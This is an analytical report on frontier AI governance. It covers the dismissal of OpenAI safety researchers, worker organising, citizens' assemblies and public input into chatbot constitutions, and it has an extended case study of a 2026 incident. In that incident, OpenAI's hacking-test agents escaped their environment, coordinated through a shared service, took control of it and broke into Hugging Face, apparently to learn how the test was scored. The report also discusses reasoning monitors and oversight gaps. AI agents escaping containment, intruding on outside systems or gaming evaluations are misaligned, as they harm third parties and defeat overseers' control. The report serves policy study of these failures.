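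About 24% of these signatories stayed anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. Signing was presumably safer when senior managers had signed too, but their support also makes the letter weaker evidence of dissent. The letter also can't show what most staff think, because few of them signed it. According to a count quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The count takes employee numbers from LinkedIn, so the totals probably include many people who don't work on research.

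Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter's wording was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that fewer prominent people would have signed a blunter letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on developers to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei and Sam Altman also backed pacing that month, but only after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Nobody can separate the effect of the letter from that of Coxon's resignation or the Hugging Face break-in. In Congress, a rewritten FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors,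 according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. No developer is yet legally required to slow down.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang signed the July letter. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

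The three had argued inside the company that it should keep its models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can search them for signs of misbehaviour. A new design might reason for longer while writing less down. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used this kind of design, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

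Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so some contact between them was part of Korbak's job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal on readable reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

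The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work. Korbak wrote that the company blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

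OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment on them.

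Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company might punish a real breach that it would have forgiven in a less critical employee. The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on which account is right, and Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders.

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and remain open to outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it agreed with the main recommendations. Its work with outside assessors continued after the dismissals. It signed agreements with four of them in November, but the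 agreements restrict which employees some of the assessors may talk to.

SB 53 would give the researchers only partial protection. Warnings to their managers about a catastrophic danger might qualify, but the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. A legislature that relies on evaluators could add accredited ones to the list, so that employees who answer their questions honestly don't have to guess whether they are risking their jobs.

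The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Their letter can't compel the company to answer, but Democrats will control the House from January and could then use subpoenas.

### Unions and the threat to leave

Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. A union contract usually requires "just cause", and an arbitrator can order the company to rehire someone it dismissed without it. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator its evidence against the three researchers.

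A union would find it much harder to influence the models themselves. American employers generally don't have to bargain over what they build. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can insist on bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London had sought to join the Communication Workers Union by April 2025, partly because they objected to military uses of Google's AI, but recognition alone wouldn't let them block a military contract.

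Specialists whose skills are scarce can sometimes change company policy without a union. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Management remained free to reverse that policy, and it dropped the promise in February 2025.

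In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he returned within days. This was probably the strongest display of staff power at any AI company, but staff used it to overrule the board responsible for supervising him. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Employees may know more than the public about a model's risks, but they also profit from its success.

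### The workers who label the data

Thousands of people who shape AI models work outside the companies that develop them, usually for a contractor. They label training examples, rate answers and remove disturbing material. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter.

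Workers who rate AI answers can notice problems that researchers miss. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that people rating answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. A rater with no medical training might have to judge an answer about a rare disease, and anyone reading the scores wouldn't know the rater lacked that training.

Outsourced AI workers have had limited success in organising. In May 2023 more than 150 workers who had moderated or labelled content for companies including Meta and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to set up a union. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta, although a contractor had employed them. In the United States, Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who had worked on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic had lost their jobs during a dispute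 over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the federal labour board. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

Organising at a contractor is difficult because the contractor can't change the developer's instructions, and the developer can take its business elsewhere. Grassley's bill would at least protect independent contractors who report a danger.

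### How a citizens' assembly works

Neither staff nor data workers can speak for everyone a model may affect. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that democratic processes rather than individual laboratories should decide the pace of AI progress. Elections give the public only a rough say in this, because voters choose between parties on many issues at once. In a citizens' assembly or a smaller deliberative panel, ordinary people consider one issue in depth.

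1. Selection. The organisers invite perhaps 10,000 households at random. If 400 people volunteer, a second draw picks 100 who match the population in age, sex, region and education. A simple draw could miss small groups. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the chance of having no member on a panel of 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%.
2. Briefing. Members receive written material and question experts who disagree with each other. Whoever chooses the experts can tilt the result, so people from opposing camps should approve the list.
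3. Deliberation. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, often over several weekends, with facilitators who keep a few people from dominating.
4. Output. Members draft recommendations and vote on them. The report should include the number of votes and the minority's reasons.
5. Response. The authority that called the assembly replies to every recommendation by a fixed date and gives reasons for any it rejects.

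In 2016 and 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament had required the government to respond to each recommendation. In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, and in the 2018 referendum 66% voted to remove the ban from the constitution.

France's climate convention brought together 150 citizens, who made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The members later rated the government's response to their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

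A citizens' assembly on frontier AI would be most useful for questions of value. For example, whether licensing is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a harmless one, and engineers have no special authority on that. An assembly would be far too slow to review each release, and its members couldn't see classified test results, but it could advise on the general standard that officials apply.

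### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have tried quicker methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, which is a list of principles that the model uses during training to judge and revise its own answers. Participants voted online on short statements and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

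The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and people who compared their answers found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which include age, disability and religion. The two models had similar political leanings. The experiment shows that a company can train on public input without making a model less useful. But participants never met or heard from experts, and the company decided how to turn their votes into principles.

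The Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024, took over one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

In August 2025 OpenAI published a similar exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked four possible answers to difficult questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and explained why it kept others unchanged. For instance, it declined to allow political content tailored to the user, because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale.

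Both companies asked how a chatbot should answer, but not whether they should train a more capable model or let one run unattended inside the company.

### When participation is only for show

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano criticised this kind of exercise in *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company invites people to contribute and then uses their presence to make a project look legitimate. A few workshops can't fix a system whose purpose harms the people who attend them. Sloane and her colleagues also pointed out that much participation is unrecognised work, as when internet users label images while proving they aren't robots.

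Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people about limited choices, and few let them help decide whether to build the system.

Defenders of participation reply that without it, a few employees usually decide alone. Those employees can learn something even from a consultation without power, as Anthropic did when half of the public's ideas differed from its own. Defenders also argue that ordinary people can handle difficult subjects. In a 2019 experiment, James Fishkin and colleagues brought together 523 American voters for a weekend of discussion, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart. These points don't answer the objection about power, but Sloane and colleagues don't oppose participation itself. They want it to last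 longer, fit the setting and recognise people's work, which is compatible with an assembly that has a right to a reply.

To distinguish real influence from the appearance of it, it helps to ask whether the decision was still open when people gave their views, whether anyone was obliged to respond to them, and whether anything changed as a result.

| Case | Decision still open? | Answer owed? | What changed |
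|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Yes | No | Companies endorsed the idea; no binding mechanism |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Only for an experimental model | No | One principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Yes, for parts of the Model Spec | No, but OpenAI published reasons | Some passages |
| French climate convention | Yes | Yes, by the president's promise | Some proposals became law, many in weaker form |
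| Irish assembly | Yes | Yes, by a resolution of parliament | A referendum and a new law |

The last check is the hardest to apply, because an authority may have already planned the change. It should publish its draft decision before the panel meets, so that anyone can compare it with the final decision.

California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions would suit such a panel. Members could meet each autumn to consider which harms the law should cover, and the Department of Technology could respond to their recommendations in its report to the legislature.

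## Testing the approaches on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face had no say when OpenAI decided to test its models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. In July 2026 hundreds of agents in one of these tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of the attack, so we can check what each approach did in practice, but we can only infer what a stronger version would have done.

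### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym in a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

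Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in a software service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents in these exchanges and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

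The three investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed OpenAI would check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

They ran their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face's report lists 17,613 actions, according to a summary by Dubach.

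| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents are exchanging messages | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
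| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | The tests continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who did it | The next day, OpenAI asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
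| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | By 25 July it has stopped all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face had therefore shut the agents out six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

### Licences and incident reports

A release licence would not have covered this test. OpenAI never planned to give customers the research model, and it ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's protective filters, so approval of the public version would not have applied.

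Licensing only the release could have added to the danger. If an authority wanted evidence of a model's hacking ability, developers would have to run tests like ExploitGym, which they run without safeguards to see the model's full ability. A licensing law would therefore also need rules for the tests, such as requiring permission to run thousands of hacking agents for days or to restart after an escape. An inspector might not have found the weakness that let the agents out on 8 July, because nobody knew about it until the agents exploited it. But OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over part of its research environment, and it decided by itself to resume two days later. A rule on restarts would have given someone else a say in that decision.

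Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

California's SB 53 was already in force, but Goyal and colleagues point out that its duty to report critical safety incidents didn't apply. The break-in caused no known injuries, and the law exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception, but the state would still have to prove a materially higher catastrophic risk.

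A wider definition would have changed little if it had covered only the break-in. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day, well within the 72 hours that New York's law will allow for most incidents. A duty to report near misses might have achieved more. If OpenAI had been required to report its 5 July findings within 72 hours, an authority would have known by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Those three days would have helped only if the authority had experts on call and the power to stop a test.

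### Six days, seven questions

OpenAI let the three investigators work at its offices for six days over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, which they estimate included a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators had no right to demand these records, so they depended on OpenAI's cooperation to get them.

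The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report.

The larger restriction was the scope. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, and what they did and why. One was added at OpenAI's request. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but depends largely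 on OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue.

The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations. METR has also described a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and test the proposed remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

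An audit before the attack might have been more useful. An auditor who read the security alerts in late June could have asked why a test continued after its agents started probing the network.

### Could the people in charge have kept up?

Before the break-in, an internal team, the on-call security staff and the incident responders each saw only part of the problem, although they had monitoring tools and OpenAI could stop a test. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't understand why those messages mattered on 5 and 6 July. So the first failure was one of judgement and communication, and slower agents wouldn't have prevented it.

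After 8 July, the agents also posted faster than one person could review. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed 194 hours. The agents' full records were far longer, often many millions of tokens. A record of 2 million tokens contains about 1.5 million words and would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that these agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view.

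OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim about an incident it already understood. The method also works only while models write their reasoning in readable form. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed had asked it to preserve that readability.

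OpenAI has also changed the default, which may matter more. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff had an alert and a good idea of its cause, but the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

Staff also had ways to raise concerns, including the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, and two employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier. A channel does little good if the people who receive its reports have already heard the warning and decided to go ahead. An employee could have gone to the attorney general instead, but in June it would have been hard to argue that agents leaving each other notes met the law's definition of a catastrophic danger. A right to halt a test, with disputes going to the board's safety committee, would have suited this situation better.

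People outside the company had no role, although a citizens' panel could have advised on how much risk a developer's tests may impose on strangers.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks.

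The state relies on two general laws that are much older than SB 53:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Under public nuisance law, it argues that the testing endangers a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

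The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. But lead paint was already in people's houses, while much of the harm that California fears from OpenAI's tests hasn't happened.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

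OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

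Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead to court-ordered safeguards and could force OpenAI to hand over evidence that gives a fuller account of what happened. That evidence could cover the questions that the outside investigators could not address. If the parties settle before trial, much of it may stay private.

Penalties paid to the state wouldn't cover Hugging Face's clean-up costs. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both companies found the same stolen credentials, which would help Hugging Face prove causation in a negligence case, and the earlier alerts would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an escape. But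 Hugging Face's losses might be mostly staff time and repairs, which American courts are less willing to compensate than physical damage.

A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits brought a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. The plaintiffs want a court to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

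### The approaches side by side

The second column records what happened, while the last two are inferences.

| Approach | What it did | What a stronger version might have done | What it could not have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Nothing, because no licence was required | Made OpenAI get approval before resuming tests on 7 July | Reveal a weakness that nobody knew about |
| Risk tiers and safety frameworks | Required OpenAI to publish a safety plan, but not to report this incident in California | Told an authority about the escapes in May and the takeover in early July | Stop the agents, unless the authority could halt a test |
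| Audit | Established how the agents behaved, after the attack | Questioned the decision of 27 June before the attack | Follow thousands of agents in real time |
| Liability | Led to a state lawsuit four months later | Made OpenAI pay Hugging Face without proof of carelessness | Make exposed data secret again |
| Human oversight | Noticed warning signs but let the tests continue | Paused the test until staff could explain the alert | Read every message as the agents wrote it |
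| Worker voice | Warned executives, who reportedly put speed first | Let staff halt a test or appeal to the board | Help with dangers that no employee had noticed |
| Participation | Nothing | Set limits on the risks that tests may impose on outsiders | Review individual tests |

### A second case and the limits of the evidence

An intrusion in Australia provides a partial check. According to California's complaint, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from government websites there. The harm could be harder to undo, because a patient can't replace a medical history the way Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords. Disclosure has also gone less smoothly. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but in November Bonta's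 office said the company still hadn't answered detailed questions about its 80 or so losses of control, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says none of the other incidents it has identified was as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The Australian case strengthens the argument for reporting duties that don't depend on injury, since a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion relies on the developer to reveal it.

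Two cases at one company can't show how often agents escape. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, but other victims may have done neither. The cases also can't show that stricter rules would have worked. They happened under mostly voluntary arrangements, so they are much better evidence of weaknesses in those arrangements than of the merits of any replacement. Nobody is known to have died in either case, so they don't show how courts, insurers or a licensing authority would cope with a catastrophe.

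Hindsight also makes the alert of 27 June look more obvious than it was. Suppose only one in 100 such alerts comes before a serious break-in. A rule that pauses the test every time would then interrupt 99 harmless tests to prevent one attack. That could well be worthwhile if each pause lasts an hour, but less so if it lasts a month. To decide, a regulator would need figures from every developer on how many alerts its staff received, how many tests they stopped and what happened when they let a test continue.

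## Choosing a combination that fits how AI is built and used

OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applies at release would not have covered it. Every regulatory instrument depends on assumptions about how companies build and use AI, so an instrument that suits a hiring tool may be useless against an agent that hacks.

### What each approach assumes

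| Approach | Assumption | Facts that strain it | Where it still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Few companies matter, and there is a clear moment to stop them | Internal use before release; constant updates | Publication of a model's weights |
| Liability | A court can trace the harm to someone who can pay | Open-weight models that run without the developer's logs; losses larger than any company's assets | Smaller injuries from a product the developer hosts |
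| Audits | A model behaves in use as it does in tests | Models that recognise tests; agents that influence one another | Company practices, and abilities that an auditor can draw out |
| Risk tiers | Officials can estimate danger in advance | New tools and permissions that change what the same model can do | Uses with a record of harm, such as hiring |
| Human oversight | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents that take many steps between instructions | Separate decisions that can wait |
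| Worker voice | The workplace can change or refuse the system | Finished models that a distant developer can alter | Caseloads, monitoring and discipline |
| Participation | The decision stays open long enough for a public debate | Several new models a year | General limits on acceptable risk |

Only a few companies still matter at the frontier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that better algorithms and cheaper computing cut the cost of any particular ability about tenfold within a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in two years. Many more companies could then afford it, so a licence would have delayed its spread by about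 two years.

The clear moment of decision is harder to find. Ball notes that developers change their models' weights almost every week. If an authority took 21 days to review each version, developers would have made about three newer ones by the time it finished. Open-weight models are an exception, because publishing the weights is a single, final step.

AI agents are particularly hard for people to oversee. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. For example, a manager might ask an agent to reduce a storage bill and be pleased with the saving, without learning that the agent had deleted the backups. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that legal requirements for "human oversight" may write vague or inconsistent ideas of it into law. A rule for agents should therefore specify whether a person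 must be able to stop an action before it takes effect or only has to review it afterwards.

Groups of agents are also harder to audit. An auditor who tested one of the July agents alone would not have seen it join hundreds of others in an attack.

Audits and whistleblowing both weaken as AI agents do more of a developer's research, because auditors have fewer people to interview and fewer employees see enough to report a danger. Complete logs of the agents' work could replace some of what those people would have known, if auditors or others had the time and tools to search them.

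Worker voice depends on timing as well as power. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before their employer installs it. It cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms can't show how common this is, but the result suggests that consultation need not make a system less useful. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes that American companies with at least 500 employees finish consulting workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or working conditions. A later update could still change the system, so employers would need to reopen talks after major changes.

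### Is AI a normal technology?

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about controls on development, because they have different expectations about what will happen next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI may transform the economy as electricity did, but that this would take decades.

Their argument distinguishes inventing a technology from using it. After a developer trains a new model, other companies have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and other safety-critical organisations adopt new methods especially slowly. Society should therefore have time to notice problems and respond.

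Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse through safeguards inside the model, because a model often lacks information about what a request is for. The same email could be honest marketing or part of a fraud. They would put most defences where the harm occurs, for instance in email filters and software fixes. They oppose restrictions on who may build powerful models because they think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies.

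Supporters of controls on development, such as Anderljung and colleagues, think dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread before society adapts. Four factual disagreements explain much of why people favor different policies.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | The case for controls on development |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can a new ability do serious harm? | Usually slowly, because organisations take time to adopt it | Possibly within days, if agents or criminals use it directly |
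| Can defenders keep up? | Mostly, because they can use AI too | Perhaps not, because they need time to repair every weak point |
| Can people control very capable systems? | Yes, with limited permissions, monitoring and ways to shut them down | Not reliably, if systems deceive their overseers or act too fast |
| Do limits on models work? | Poorly, because knowledge spreads and costs fall | Long enough to prepare, while few companies can build them |

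The events of 2026 don't settle the dispute. In July, slow adoption by other organisations gave no protection, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. But Hugging Face found the agents and shut them out with its own defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which suggests that society may have less time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such tasks are the easiest to automate and that other organisations still have to put the results to use.

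Their argument is therefore more convincing for harm that comes through products than for harm during internal testing. Both sides have reason to support incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, so legislators can act on these before the wider disagreement is settled. Regulators could also publish figures that bear on the disagreement, such as how long companies take to fix flaws that a new model finds and how long agents work without human input. A law could tighten controls automatically if those figures passed a set limit.

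### Shavell's four tests

Even with agreed forecasts, legislators would have to choose between holding companies liable after an accident and regulating them beforehand. Steven Shavell, the economist who described the judgment-proof problem, set out four tests for this choice in a 1984 article. By these tests, liability is the better choice if companies understand the risk better than officials do, and if occasional lawsuits would cost less than constant supervision. Regulation is better if a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued.

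| Test | Biased hiring tool | Catastrophic cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The vendor and employer, who hold the data: favours liability | Developers know the model, while governments know more about hostile states and national networks: mixed |
| Can the company pay? | Usually: favours liability | Probably not in full: favours regulation |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Easily, because applicants see only a rejection: favours regulation | Often, if criminals used the model or removed its safeguards: favours regulation |
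| What would each approach cost to run? | Approving every tool would be expensive, but so are long lawsuits: mixed | Supervising a few developers is cheap compared with the possible damage: favours regulation |

Derek Mobley's case shows how the tests work for hiring. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 the court let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. More than three years into the case, the court was still deciding which claims could go forward. On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed more of them, including a claim that the software had used gaps in work history as a stand-in for disability.

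Most job applicants rejected by an AI tool would never get far with a lawsuit, because a single rejection is almost no evidence of discrimination. Under American law, if applicants can show that a tool rejects a protected group disproportionately, the employer must prove that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. The main obstacle is finding that pattern. A sensible combination would keep liability and add a duty to publish acceptance rates by group. Employers wouldn't need a licence for each tool, and applicants and their lawyers would know when to sue.

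The cyberattack calls for a different combination. Suppose supervising the frontier developers costs $200 million a year and a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. Leaving aside the cost of delaying useful models, supervision pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 0.2 percentage points ($200 million ÷ $100 billion). Officials may not know which precautions work, but the choice can't be left to developers because the prospect of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful.

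Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* goes further and argues that only rules set in advance can work against catastrophe, because nobody can pay for such harm afterwards. The article overlooks Weil's proposal to make developers pay after near misses, but it gives a good reason not to rely on a company's own judgement. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, so a long pause would be very expensive for the company.

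### When a rule doesn't match the harm

Shavell's tests help a legislature choose between broad approaches, but it can still aim the chosen rule at the wrong thing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this "regulatory mismatch" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their main example is the fear that chatbots will help someone make a biological weapon. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbot in a widely reported experiment, so limiting chatbots might achieve little. Controlling laboratories or raw materials could work better if they are scarcer than AI models.

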